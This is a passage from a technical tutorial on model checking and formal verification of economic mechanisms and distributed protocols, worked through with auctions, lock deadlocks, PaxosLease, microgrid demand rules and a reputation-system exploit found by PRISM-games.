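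In the second-price auction the winner pays the other bid. The formula quantifies over whole strategies, and a strategy assigns a bid to each of four possible values, so each bidder has 4⁴ = 256 of them. From any given start, however, a bidder's gain depends only on her value, her bid and the rival's bid. The check reduces to 2 bidders × 4 values × 4 rival bids × 3 false bids = 96 comparisons. Twelve of them concern Ann when her value is 2/3. Her gains are:

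| Ann's bid | Ben bids 0 | Ben bids 1/3 | Ben bids 2/3 | Ben bids 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 (true) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |

No column has a higher number than the column for the true bid. Ann loses the painting if she bids 0 and Ben bids 1/3, and she overpays if they both bid 1. Across all 96 comparisons, the false bid is worse in 28, makes no difference in 68 and is never better, so DSE(θ̂) has value 1 in all 16 initial positions. In the first-price auction, the false bid is better in 14 of the 96 comparisons. These results cover only two bidders and this list of amounts.

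If both report truthfully, the second-price auction also satisfies IR, Eff and WBB. It violates SBB in the nine of 16 type pairs where both values are above zero, because the winner's payment leaves the group of bidders. Adding SBB to the specification may leave no mechanism that satisfies it, even if every formula in it is reasonable. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that strategy-proofness, efficiency and budget balance can't in general hold together. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) strengthens this for deterministic mechanisms by showing that a strategy-proof and budget-balanced mechanism must ignore the valuation of at least one participant, who receives the others' payments.

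### Errors in specifications

Some errors in formulas are slips, and tools catch only some of these. A tool can automatically reject a formula that lacks the binding (Ag, s), because such a formula leaves the bidders without strategies and is therefore incomplete by Maubert and colleagues' definition.

Their formula for Pareto optimality contains an error that a syntax check would not detect. An outcome is Pareto optimal if any alternative that is better for some participant a is worse for some participant b, but the printed formula uses a's type to compute b's gain from the alternative. Suppose a painting must be sold to Ann or Ben at a fixed price of 1, and is worth 1/3 to Ann and 1 to Ben. If Ann buys it, she loses 2/3. If Ben buys it, neither of them loses anything, so the sale to Ann is not Pareto optimal. The formula classifies it as Pareto optimal because using Ann's type for Ben gives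 him a loss of 2/3 when he buys the painting. A designer would find this error by trying the formula on a few outcomes that are obviously Pareto optimal or obviously not.

#### Formulas that are true for an empty reason

The formula G (tie → F has(Ann)) means "after every tie, Ann eventually gets the painting". In a model where only one bidder can act at a time, ties never occur, so the formula is true whatever the tie-break rule. Engineers call this vacuity. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), following earlier work by Beer and colleagues, defines a formula as vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula leaves the verdict unchanged. Here the checker can replace "F has(Ann)" with "false". The formula then means that no tie ever happens, which is still true in this model, so the original result provided no evidence about Ann.

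Claims about equilibria can also be vacuously true. Maubert and colleagues state their revenue guarantee in the form ∀s. Eq(s) → …, which means "in every equilibrium, the revenue is at least …". In the first-price auction above, a bidder with value 1 has no dominant strategy. If Ann's value is 1, for example, her only best bid against 0 is 0, and her only best bid against 1/3 is 1/3. The auction then has no dominant strategy equilibrium, so the claim "in every dominant strategy equilibrium, the seller receives at least 1" is true.

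*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs and supervises AI agents, states that commercial model checkers now test for vacuity as a standard step after a property passes. It adds that no equivalent exists for the hand-written commands and test suites used to decide whether an agent's work is acceptable.

#### Sample executions

A checker can also return an execution in which the formula is true for the intended reason, such as one in which a tie occurs and Ann then wins. *LASA* (2025), a paper on security properties of computer chips, calls this an interesting witness and describes how to get one. The user asks the checker to verify that no such execution exists, and any counterexample is the witness. If the checker finds none, there is reason to doubt the formula.

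One execution can explain why something is possible, but not why it always holds. *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (2012) notes that explaining why a formula about all executions holds may require the whole system. For Strategy Logic formulas, the useful example is a strategy, and the checker that Čermák and colleagues built can construct strategies that satisfy a specification.

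Neither vacuity tests nor samples reveal that a formula is too weak. The check for efficiency begins with ∃s, so a mechanism passes if it has one efficient equilibrium. The second-price auction passes because of its truthful equilibrium, which is also what a sample would show. But the auction has an inefficient equilibrium too. Suppose the painting is worth 1/3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and Ann bids 1 while Ben bids 0. This is a Nash equilibrium because Ann pays nothing and Ben can't outbid her, yet the painting goes to the person who values it less.

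On this grid, the problem remains even if the claim is restricted to dominant strategies. In the table, Ann earns exactly as much by bidding 1/3 as by bidding her true value of 2/3. Likewise, if Ben's value is 1/3, he does as well by bidding 2/3 as by bidding 1/3. When both make these untruthful bids, Ben wins a painting that Ann values more. The auction therefore fails the stronger formula "every dominant strategy equilibrium is efficient", partly because the amounts are so coarse.

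#### Several specifications of the same requirement

Another safeguard is to formalize a requirement more than once, preferably with different people doing it. The literature contains at least three versions of individual rationality. *A General Framework for the Logical Representation of Combinatorial Exchange Protocols* (2021) requires that nobody makes a loss at any stage of any path. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) requires each participant to have a strategy that prevents the outcomes she dislikes. Maubert and colleagues require that nobody makes a loss in an equilibrium. The first-price auction fails the first version, because a bidder with value 1/3 who wins with a bid of 1 loses 2/3. It passes the second because bidding one's value never leads to a loss, and the third because no bidder would accept a loss in equilibrium. Comparing the versions shows that the designer must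 decide whether the rules should protect bidders from their own mistakes, a question the English phrase leaves open.

For simple logics, a program can check whether two formulations of a property are equivalent in every model. *Reasoning about Social Choice Functions* (2011) presents a logic for one-round votes in which a computer could, in principle, verify that strategy-proofness coincides with monotonicity, because an algorithm can decide whether any given formula of that logic is satisfiable. Mittelmann and colleagues report that no algorithm can do this for quantitative Strategy Logic, so designers have to compare formulations on particular models.

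Agreement between specifications is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. Two formulas may look identical but differ in the strategies that ∀t covers. Mittelmann (2022), in *Formally Reasoning about Strategies in Mechanisms*, describes a variant that limits strategies to short lists of condition-action rules, which is closer to how people bid. A strategy profile that is stable against these simple departures may be unstable against complicated ones. All three versions of individual rationality compare a bidder's position with what she would have by staying away, so none of them would detect that a bidder with only 1/2 in the bank can't pay the 2/3 she owes.

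The checks above do not detect requirements that nobody wrote down. The second-price auction with truthful bids is strategy-proof, individually rational and efficient, and it never runs a deficit. The formulas for these properties are all correct, non-vacuous and true, but in seven of the 16 type pairs at least one bidder values the painting at 0, so the seller gives it away for nothing. The designer has to think of the seller and add a formula for the revenue or a minimum price.

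## How a model checker searches every execution

A model checker works through a model's finitely many states in a way that depends on whether the specification is a safety or liveness property.

### Searching backwards from the bad states

For a safety property, the designer marks the bad states, such as those in which two bidders have the painting. The checker then determines whether any execution reaches one:

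1. Put all the bad states into a set.
2. Add every state from which a single move leads into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. If the set contains an initial state, some execution reaches a bad state. Otherwise none does.

The procedure always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one of finitely many states. If the final set contains no initial state, then every execution starts outside the set and no move from outside leads into it. These two facts satisfy Pnueli's condition for an invariant, so the search also produces a proof.

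Suppose Ann and Ben each run a program that transfers money between two accounts. A program needs the locks on both accounts before it can make a transfer, and only one program at a time can hold each lock. Each program first locks the account it pays from, then locks the other, and later releases both together. Ann pays from account 1 into account 2 and Ben pays from account 2 into account 1, so Ann's program takes lock 1 and then lock 2, while Ben's takes them in the opposite order.

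A state records who holds each lock. "Ann/–" means that Ann holds lock 1 and lock 2 is free. Six of the nine combinations are reachable: –/–, Ann/–, Ann/Ann, –/Ben, Ben/Ben and Ann/Ben. The last is a deadlock because Ann is waiting for lock 2, Ben is waiting for lock 1, and neither releases a lock until they hold both.

The bad states are the two in which each program holds one lock, Ann/Ben and Ben/Ann. The first round of the backward search adds Ann/– and –/Ben, from which one more move leads to Ann/Ben. The second round adds –/–, the initial state. The deadlock is therefore two moves from the start, and the checker prints the path:

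| Step | Move | Lock 1 | Lock 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | free | free |
| 1 | Ann takes lock 1 | Ann | free |
| 2 | Ben takes lock 2 | Ann | Ben |
| | deadlock: no move possible | | |

At step 2 of the counterexample, Ben takes a lock that is useless to him without lock 1, which Ann already has. If he had to take lock 1 first, he would wait for it, and Ann could finish. The designer therefore changes the rule so that both programs take lock 1 first, whichever way the money goes.

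The new model has five reachable states: –/–, Ann/–, Ann/Ann, Ben/– and Ben/Ben. The backward search again starts from Ann/Ben and Ben/Ann. It adds –/Ben and –/Ann and then stops, because no move leads to a state where a program holds only lock 2. The initial state isn't among these four states, so no execution reaches the deadlock.

None of those four states can occur, so the backward search explored only impossible situations. Many checkers instead search forwards from the initial states and visit only the states they can reach from there. One of them is TLC, the standard checker for the specification language TLA+. *AgentRFC* (2026), a paper on the security of protocols for AI agents, describes its counterexamples as minimal traces from an initial state to the violation. Because TLC stops at the first violation, the researchers checked their 11 properties in separate runs to get a counterexample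 for each one that failed.

Some tools represent a deadlock as a state that repeats forever, rather than as a state without moves. *R-CHECK* (Abd Alrahman, Azzopardi and Piterman, 2022) does this when it translates models for the checker nuXmv. A designer who uses such a model has to describe the deadlock in a formula.

Other repairs would also remove the deadlock in the counterexample. For example, each program could release its first lock whenever the second is taken. But this allows an execution in which each program takes one lock, releases it and starts again, forever. No state in this execution is bad, but neither program ever makes a payment.

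### Searching for a cycle

Finding such an execution requires a liveness check. An infinite execution of a finite model must revisit some state, and if an LTL formula fails, it fails in at least one execution that consists of a finite path followed by a cycle that repeats forever. The checker searches for an execution of this form that violates the formula.

The checker first negates the formula and converts the result into a Büchi automaton, a graph that reads an execution state by state. Some nodes are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts an execution if it can pass through accepting nodes infinitely often while reading it. According to *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), Wolper, Vardi and Sistla showed that every LTL formula has such an automaton. The checker then combines the model and the automaton into a graph of pairs,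 in which both move together, and looks for a reachable cycle through an accepting node. Such a cycle gives an execution that is possible in the model and violates the original formula. If there is no such cycle, the formula holds.

Take the repaired lock model and the formula "whenever Ben holds lock 1, he eventually holds both locks". The negation is "at some point Ben holds lock 1, and from then on he never holds both". Its automaton has two nodes:

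- *Watch* accepts nothing and can read any state. When Ben holds only lock 1, the automaton may move to *stuck*.
- *Stuck* is accepting. The automaton can remain there only as long as Ben doesn't hold both locks.

Six pairs are reachable: the five model states with *watch*, and Ben/– with *stuck*. From the last pair, the model's only move is for Ben to take lock 2, and then the automaton can't continue. No cycle passes through *stuck*, so the formula holds.

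The simpler formula "Ben eventually holds both locks" fails. The automaton for its negation has a single accepting node and can continue as long as Ben doesn't hold both locks. The combined graph contains the cycle –/–, Ann/–, Ann/Ann, –/–, in which Ann makes one payment after another and Ben never gets a turn. The formula holds once the designer adds the assumption that Ben eventually gets lock 1 if it keeps becoming free. The software that hands out the locks has to make this assumption true, for example by keeping a queue.

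SPIN finds accepting cycles with two nested searches. The outer search explores the pairs, and whenever it finishes exploring beyond an accepting pair, the inner search looks for a path back to that pair. SPIN generates the pairs as it needs them, so it may find a violation before building most of the graph. Gaiser and Schwoon (2009), in *Comparison of Algorithms for Checking Emptiness on Büchi Automata*, tested several alternatives on a large set of benchmarks, and their best algorithm was about 33% faster on average than SPIN's. Hammer, Knapp and Merz, in *Truly On-The-Fly LTL Model Checking*, also generate the automaton during the search, which can save considerable time and memory when the formula is large.

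The search takes time proportional to |M| · 2^|φ|, where |M| is the size of the model and |φ| is the length of the formula. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) attributes this result to Vardi and Wolper. The time grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but most formulas are short, so the size of the model is usually the bigger problem in practice.

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by replaying it in the model, but trusting a verdict of "true" means trusting that the checker has no bugs. *Certifying Emptiness of Timed Büchi Automata* (2020) therefore presents a method for models with clocks in which the checker supports a "true" verdict with a certificate that a separate program can check.

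### State explosion

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, which engineers call state explosion. The Dutch auction of Maubert and colleagues shows how quickly this happens. Let there be n bidders, m price steps (and so m + 1 prices), and k possible types for each bidder. Counted as before, one combination of types has m + 1 open positions, n(m + 1) sold ones and one unsold one, which makes (n + 1)(m + 1) + 1. There are kⁿ combinations of types, so the total is

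((n + 1)(m + 1) + 1) · kⁿ

With two bidders, three steps and three types, this gives the 117 positions counted earlier. With 10 bidders, 10 steps and 10 types, it gives 122 × 10¹⁰, or about 1.2 trillion. Nearly all the growth comes from the types. Doubling the price steps to 20 nearly doubles the total, but adding an eleventh bidder multiplies it by almost 11.

*HEAL* (2026), a paper on how replicated databases recover from crashes, reports a TLC run that explored 138 million distinct states in 26 minutes on a workstation with 16 cores and 64 GB of memory. At that speed, checking the large Dutch auction would take about 160 days. A list of the visited states, at 8 bytes each, would fill almost 10 terabytes.

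Model size can vary greatly even between similar tasks. *EPIC* (2026) checks protocols by which network switches combine data from several computers, using a checker based on TLA+ that also prunes states. The model of one operation had 14,136 distinct states and took 3 seconds to check. The model of another operation, in a different mode of the same system, had 439 million and took 146 minutes on 75 cores. In both models, each computer sends only three request packets and the network loses at most one. Many useful protocols have much smaller models than the larger of these. In *TraceFix* (2026), TLC checked every one of a set of coordination protocols for AI agents in under a minute.

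### Decision diagrams

Symbolic model checking handles whole sets of states at once. The checker stores a set as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about a state, arranged in a fixed order and ending in "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram merges branches whose remaining questions and answers are identical. The backward search works as before, except that one operation computes the predecessors of an entire set. The checker can easily detect when the set has stopped changing, because equal sets have identical diagrams when the order of questions is fixed.

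The size of a diagram depends much more on how regular the set is than on how many states it contains. In the Dutch auction, whether a position is reachable doesn't depend on the types. The diagram for all 1.2 trillion reachable positions therefore tests only the price, the allocation and whether the auction is over, which keeps it small.

However, the diagram's size is hard to predict. For example, a diagram can represent the set of states in which Ann's and Ben's bids, each a ten-digit binary number, are equal. It needs 30 questions if it compares the bids digit by digit, but 3,069 if all the questions about Ann's digits come before any about Ben's, because it then has to keep track of her whole bid. For multiplication, the diagram grows exponentially whatever the order of the questions, which can be a problem in auctions where a payment is a price times a quantity.

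### Bounded search

A satisfiability solver is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. To use one, the checker writes "there is an execution that reaches a bad state within k moves" as a single formula:

Init(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

The formula is true when s₀ is an initial state, each state leads to the next, and at least one of them is bad. For the original lock model, it has no solution for k = 1 but has one for k = 2, in which the values of s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the counterexample in the table above.

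Bounded search often finds errors quickly because it doesn't have to store the visited states. However, if the solver finds no solution, that only rules out violations within k moves. The result covers the whole model once k reaches the distance from the start to the farthest reachable state, which is 2 for the repaired locks and 11 for the Dutch auction with ten price steps. Designers often don't know this distance in advance, and it can be large: 41 in the *HEAL* run and 115 in the largest model in *EPIC*.

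TLA+ users can use either approach. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts TLC, which lists states one by one, with Apalache, which translates the model into constraints for a solver and so can explore some behaviour that TLC cannot.

### Skipping equivalent executions

Suppose ten bidders each send one sealed bid over a network. The bids can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders, and there are 1,024 possible states, one for each set of bids that could have arrived so far. If the mechanism doesn't read the bids until the deadline, the order makes no difference. Partial-order reduction then lets the checker follow a single order, which passes through only 11 of these states.

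The checker has to recognise when this is safe. In each state it selects some of the possible actions and ignores the others for the time being. Dima and Jamroga list three conditions for the selection:

- No action that interferes with a selected action can happen before a selected one does.
- Every cycle in the reduced model contains a state in which the checker follows all possible actions. Otherwise it could put off an action forever.
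- The selected actions don't change any fact that the formula mentions.

In the original lock model, the checker has to explore both opening moves. Following only Ann's would violate the first condition, because Ben could take lock 2 and then lock 1 before she acts, and his taking lock 1 would interfere with her taking it.

The reduction preserves every LTL formula that doesn't use X ("in the next state"), because formulas with X can depend on the order the checker ignored. Dima and Jamroga report that it also works for ATL formulas without X, provided that the participants have imperfect information and the formula doesn't nest one claim about ability inside another. The reduction fails for participants who can see the whole state.

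Symmetry reduction shrinks the search by using the fact that participants are often interchangeable. If bidders differ only in their names, the checker only has to track how many have each type, not which ones. For ten bidders and ten types, this leaves 92,378 combinations instead of 10 billion. Once somebody has won, the checker must also track the winner's type, which raises the number to 486,200. This reduces the Dutch auction from 1.2 trillion positions to about 6.5 million. At the speed of the *HEAL* run, which also used symmetry reduction, the search would take a little over a minute.

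The formula must also treat the bidders alike. "Every auction ends" meets this condition, but "Ann never wins at price 1" fails it because it singles out Ann. Checking incentives is harder still, because the tie-break rule favours Ann over Ben. The two bidders are interchangeable when checking which positions can occur, since either can win at any price by bidding alone, but not when checking what each can secure.

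### Abstraction and refinement

Abstraction merges states that differ only in details that seem irrelevant. If a property of the Dutch auction doesn't mention types, the checker can drop them and search 122 positions instead of 1.2 trillion. Dropping them loses nothing here because the types don't affect the possible moves.

Usually it is less obvious which details matter, so the checker starts with a coarse model and refines it. Suppose the coarse version of the repaired lock model tracks how many locks each program holds but not which ones. The group "Ann one, Ben none" then contains both Ann/– and –/Ann. The coarse model has a move from one group to another if any state in the first has a move to any state in the second. In –/Ann, Ben can take lock 1, so the coarse model has a path from the start to "one lock each", which is the deadlock.

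The checker tries to replay this path in the full model but fails, because Ann's first lock is always lock 1 and Ben then has to wait. The counterexample is a false alarm, so the checker splits the group into Ann/– and –/Ann. The same happens once more with the roles reversed. After the second split, no path to the deadlock remains. The property also holds in the full model, because every real execution has a counterpart in the coarse one. This example ends with eight groups for nine states, so it saves almost nothing, but in a large model many groups may never need splitting.

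The coarse model can have executions that the full model lacks. Checking it can therefore prove that something holds in every execution of the full model, but not that something is possible in at least one. For models with infinitely many states, the refinement may never end. Dima and Jamroga describe a stricter kind of merging, based on a relation called bisimulation, that preserves ATL formulas about ability, but someone has to construct the smaller model by hand.

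Abd Alrahman and colleagues argue that decision diagrams, abstraction and bounded search can only mitigate state explosion. They also want modelling languages for describing interactions compactly, so that the model is smaller from the start.

### Tools and a recent case

Five widely used checkers differ in the properties they handle and in how they search:

| Tool | Main use | Search |
|---|---|---|
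| SPIN | LTL properties of message protocols | one state at a time, with partial-order reduction |
| NuSMV and its successor nuXmv | LTL and CTL properties of hardware and other finite systems | decision diagrams or a satisfiability solver |
| TLC | TLA+ specifications of distributed systems | one state at a time, with optional symmetry reduction |
| MCMAS | what participants know and can bring about | decision diagrams |
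| PRISM | probabilities, as in PCTL | numerical calculation, often on a form of decision diagram |

PRISM's calculation resembles the backward search, but it gives each state a number instead of a mark. Bad states get 1. In a model where only chance determines the next move, every other state gets the average of its successors' numbers, weighted by the probability of each move. PRISM can repeat this step until the numbers almost stop changing.

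*PaxosLease Revisited* (Trencséni, 2026) shows in detail what a check with TLC can find. A lease is a lock that expires by itself, so a program that crashes while holding one doesn't block the others forever. Trencséni and two colleagues described the PaxosLease protocol in 2012, and he helped build it into two open source databases. A program gets the lease if a majority of a group of computers, called acceptors, agree, and at most one program may hold it at a time. Leslie Lamport, who created TLA+, suggested by email in 2009 that Trencséni write the protocol in TLA+ and use the checker to debug it. Trencséni did so seventeen years later, and TLC found executions in which two programs hold the lease at once.

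One of these executions has 40 states and includes the restart of an acceptor. After a program gives up its lease, its earlier request reaches one of the acceptors late. The acceptor records the old lease again, overwriting another program's current lease. Then the first program's release message also arrives late and clears the record. The acceptor now has no record of any lease, so it can help grant a new one while the second program is still acting as the owner. A tester would probably not think of this sequence. Trencséni changed the rules so that an acceptor never replaces another owner's live lease, and the same search then found no violation.

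He also weakened the protocol in five ways, one rule at a time, to test whether TLC would detect the faults. It found two simultaneous owners in every variant, which is good evidence that the formula wasn't vacuously true. The counterexamples had between 18 and 43 states, so a search limited to 15 moves would have missed all five.

The successful checks covered at most two programs competing for the lease, three acceptors and one restart per program. Even so, the recorded runs explored more than five billion distinct states. Trencséni stopped two broader searches after 3.9 and 4.5 billion states, while the queue of unexplored states was still growing. Neither had found a violation, but an unfinished search cannot rule one out. Even the finished searches don't cover a fourth acceptor, so a designer who wants more than three needs a proof that holds for any number of participants.

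## Checking incentives and strategic ability

The PaxosLease check covered every order of events because a network can deliver messages in any order. When participants have interests, some executions of a mechanism are likely because somebody gains from them, and others are unlikely because somebody would have to act against their own interest.

Suppose Ann's and Ben's households share a water pump that breaks down. Each household can report the fault or stay silent. Reporting costs 1, a repair is worth 3 to each household, and one report is enough. The property "the pump gets repaired" fails an ordinary check because the model includes an execution in which nobody reports. But this execution isn't a Nash equilibrium, since either household would gain 2 by reporting. In the equilibria, exactly one household reports and the pump gets repaired.

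Now suppose the repair firm only comes after two reports. If both households report, the pump gets repaired and each gains 2. This is an equilibrium, because neither does better by staying silent. It is also an equilibrium for neither to report, because a household that reported alone would lose 1 and the pump would stay broken.

Checks of this kind go by the name of *rational verification*. The input is a model, the participants' preferences and a property, and there are two possible questions:

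- Does the property hold in at least one execution that a Nash equilibrium produces?
- Does it hold in every such execution?

The answer to both questions is yes under the first reporting rule, but only the first answer is yes under the second rule. One good equilibrium may be enough if the designer can steer participants towards it, for instance by shipping software that reports faults by default. Otherwise the designer needs the property to hold in every equilibrium, and should also check that an equilibrium exists, because the property holds trivially if there are none.

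### Searching against opponents

Questions about ability are simpler than questions about equilibria because they don't depend on what the other participants want. The checker can use the backward search from the previous section with a stricter rule for adding states. To check whether a coalition can reach a goal, it starts with the set of goal states and adds a state only if the coalition has a joint action there that leads into the set whatever the other participants do.

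In the Dutch auction, for example, Ann can be sure of getting the painting by bidding at the opening price, because she wins ties. Ben has no such guarantee, because in every open position, Ann might bid when he does. The search for his goal therefore adds no open positions.

To verify a Nash equilibrium, the checker has to compare whole strategies. It fixes a strategy for each participant, works out what everyone gains, and then tries every alternative strategy for each participant in turn.

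### What the checks cost

The difficulty of checking depends on the logic, on how much of the state participants see, and on whether they remember the past. Maubert and colleagues proved that checking an SLK[F] formula is PSPACE-complete if the functions in the formula are easy to compute and strategies depend only on the current position. The memory required then grows at most polynomially with the size of the model and the formula, though the running time can still be exponential. The problem is also as hard as any that can be solved with polynomial memory.

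Checking the Dutch auction with three types can take many comparisons but needs little memory. Ann and Ben have 4,096 uniform strategies each, so there are about 16.8 million pairs. Testing each pair against all 8,192 unilateral changes takes up to 137 billion comparisons. But the checker needs to store only the current pair and one alternative at a time, as three lists of 12 yes-or-no entries.

The table gives the main results, including some for the logics in earlier sections:

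| Question | Participants see | They remember | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | the whole state | anything (makes no difference) | time proportional to model size × formula length |
| ATL | part of the state | nothing | at least as hard as any problem in NP |
| ATL | part of the state | everything | undecidable |
| SLK[F] | part of the state | nothing | PSPACE-complete |
| Nash equilibria with LTL goals | the whole state | everything | doubly exponential time |
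| Strategy Logic | the whole state | everything | decidable, but beyond any fixed number of nested exponentials |

(NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Whether it can always find one quickly is a famous open question.)

Hidden information makes checking require more computation. A uniform strategy must choose the same action in all states that an agent can't tell apart, but the backward search chooses an action separately in each state. The checker therefore has to try combinations of choices.

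Checking strategic ability is much harder when strategies can use memory. A strategy without memory is a finite table, but one that uses the whole past needs an entry for each of infinitely many possible histories. When several participants coordinate but observe different things, each one's best action depends on what the others may have seen at every earlier step. Such a model can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can determine for every model whether the participants have a strategy that achieves their goal. A designer can still limit memory to a fixed number of past steps and add those steps to the state, which makes the model larger.

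### A rule for sharing electricity

A microgrid is a neighbourhood that meets much of its electricity demand from local sources such as wind and solar power. In 2011 Hildmann and Saffre proposed a rule for households to follow to avoid peaks in demand. Their simulations showed that the rule reduces both peak demand and total cost, provided every household follows it. PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management* and Simaitis's doctoral thesis examine whether a household has any reason to follow it. Both use PRISM-games, which extends the checker PRISM to models in which participants compete.

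The model covers three days of 16 time steps each. In every step:

1. A program called the distribution manager contacts one household at random.
2. If that household has no job running, a new one arrives with a probability that depends on the time of day, from 27% in the quietest steps to 91% at the peak. The job lasts one, two, three or four steps with equal probability.
3. The household looks at the price, which is the number of jobs that would be running if it started its own. If the price is at most 1.5, it starts the job.
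4. If the price is higher, it starts the job with an agreed probability, P_start, and otherwise drops it.

Since prices are whole numbers, a limit of 1.5 means a household starts freely only when nothing else is running. When *k* jobs are running, each costs *k* per step, so the total cost per step is *k*². A household's value in a step is 1/*k* if its job is running and 0 otherwise.

Simaitis first calculated the best value of P_start, to the nearest 0.05, on the assumption that everybody complies. The table shows these values together with the model sizes and times that PRISM reports for a PC with 32 GB of memory:

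| Households | Best P_start | States | Building the model (s) | Checking one property (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 5,302 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 33,528 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 178,272 | 2.9 | 16.6 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 743,904 | 14.5 | 69.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 2,384,369 | 56.9 | 232.1 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 6,241,312 | 215.0 | 749.6 |

With two households, the best probability is 1, so a household never drops a job and the limit has no effect. The rule requires restraint only when there are three or more households.

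#### Why a household would ignore the limit

Suppose Ben's job has two steps left and Ann gets a new job that also lasts two steps. If Ann drops her job, Ben gets a value of 1 per step, 2 in total, and Ann gets nothing. If she starts it, each household gets 1/2 per step. Starting the job therefore leaves Ann better off by 1 and Ben worse off by 1, and it raises the cost over the two steps from 2 to 8.

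PRISM-games checks this over all three days with queries in rPATL, a version of ATL with probabilities and rewards. The query for one household is

⟨⟨p1⟩⟩ R{value1} max=? [F time = max_time]

and means "the highest expected total value that household 1 can secure by the end of the last day". The checker extends PRISM's backward calculation to states in which participants choose. If the coalition chooses, the state gets the highest of its successors' values, and if somebody else chooses, it gets the lowest. The checker then adds the value earned in the state itself.

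In the model, coalition members may ignore the price limit whenever they like. Simaitis ran the query for coalitions of every size, from one household to all of them. Individuals and small coalitions had a higher expected value per household than any larger coalition. He concludes that users can ignore the proposed method, which is a serious weakness in a scheme that depends on cooperation.

The comparison between coalition sizes is less convincing than the gain from cheating. Simaitis defines a coalition's value in a step as the number of jobs it is running, divided by the product of that number and the number of all running jobs. If only Ann's and Ben's jobs are running, the coalition of both has a value of 2/(2 × 2) = 1/2, or 1/4 per household, while Ann as a coalition of one has a value of 1/2. The value per household is therefore lower for the larger coalition even if everyone behaves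 the same way. Ann's gain from ignoring the limit doesn't depend on this effect, as the example shows.

#### The repair

The proposed remedy lets the distribution manager cancel one job per step whenever the cost exceeds the limit, which happens as soon as two jobs are running. With this change, if the households outside a coalition follow the original rule, full cooperation is the best option and small coalitions can no longer guarantee themselves more by deviating.

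In the published code, the manager is a separate player outside every household coalition, so the query calculates what a coalition is guaranteed even if the manager makes the choice that hurts it most. When Ann starts her job while Ben's is running, that choice is to cancel Ann's job, and she gains nothing. If the manager cancelled Ben's job instead, Ann would get 2, twice what she got by cheating under the original rule. If it tossed a coin, she would get 1 on average, the same as under the original rule.

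The deterrent therefore depends on the manager cancelling the right job, but the model has no record of who started a job above the limit. Under the worst-case assumption, a household that started its job when nothing else was running can have it cancelled because a neighbour started a second job. Before deploying the repair, a designer would have to add that record, specify how the manager chooses which job to cancel, and run the check again.

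Treating all outsiders as opponents is cautious when the coalition consists of honest participants, because whatever they can guarantee against opponents they can also guarantee against indifferent outsiders. For a coalition of cheats the same assumption is optimistic, because a check that finds no guaranteed profit leaves open that they may still profit when nobody is trying to stop them.

#### Seven households or 100,000

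Hildmann and Saffre simulated up to 100,000 households. The game model handles at most seven, because the number of states grows exponentially and the computer runs out of memory. But the simulated households had fixed behaviour, so none could discover that it would benefit from ignoring the limit. Simaitis argues that the pattern is already clear in the small models.

In these models, the manager contacts only one household per step, so the whole neighbourhood gets at most nine new jobs a day on average, however many households there are. (A comment in the code gives nine as the number per household.) Since no job lasts longer than four steps, at most four can run at once. The larger models, including the seven-household one, therefore spread the same demand over more households and can't show what happens when a growing neighbourhood competes for power.

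### An attack on a reputation system

In another of Simaitis's studies, a checker found a way to exploit a reputation system. Users of a network provide services to one another, and each provider keeps a trust score between 0 and 10 for every customer. The score starts at 5, rises by 1 when the customer pays and falls when she doesn't. When a customer requests a service, the provider takes a weighted average of its own score for her and the average score that the other providers report, and accepts if the result is at least 5.

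The model has three providers and one customer, and the query computes the largest number of services the customer can obtain without paying. With equal weights and a penalty of 2 points for not paying, she can pay for five services and then get an unlimited number free. The averaging causes this weakness. If the other providers report a score of 10, half of that is 5, which is enough for a provider to keep accepting a customer it has itself learned to distrust completely.

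Giving a provider's own score a weight of 0.8 removes this attack, because the others' reports can then contribute at most 2 points. If the score is also reset to 0 after one unpaid service, the customer gets at most three unpaid services in the results for up to 20 services.

Simaitis argues that three providers are enough to find strategies that also work in larger networks, although the attack becomes more expensive as more providers share their scores. Earlier PRISM analyses of the protocol used models without competing players.

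### Mechanisms with chance and private values

The household and reputation models include probabilities, but every participant can see the whole state. In most auctions, bidders know their own values but have only probabilities for the other bidders' values. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2023) shows how to check such mechanisms with Probabilistic Strategy Logic. It distinguishes between properties that hold before anyone knows their own type (*ex ante*), when each participant knows only their own type (*interim*), and when all types are known (*ex post*).

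The difference decides who would agree to take part. Suppose Ann and Ben are considering a shared playground. Each of them would either gain 3 from it or lose 1, with equal probability and independently of the other. They each report their value, and they build the playground if the total isn't negative. To make honesty worthwhile, the mechanism pays each of them the average benefit that their report brings to the other:

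- A report of +3 means that the playground certainly gets built, which is worth 1 to the other person on average.
- A report of −1 means that it gets built only if the other person wants it, which is worth 3/2 on average.

Ben pays Ann her amount and Ann pays Ben his, so their net payments sum to zero. This is a small case of the dAGVA mechanism, named after the economists d'Aspremont, Gérard-Varet and Arrow.

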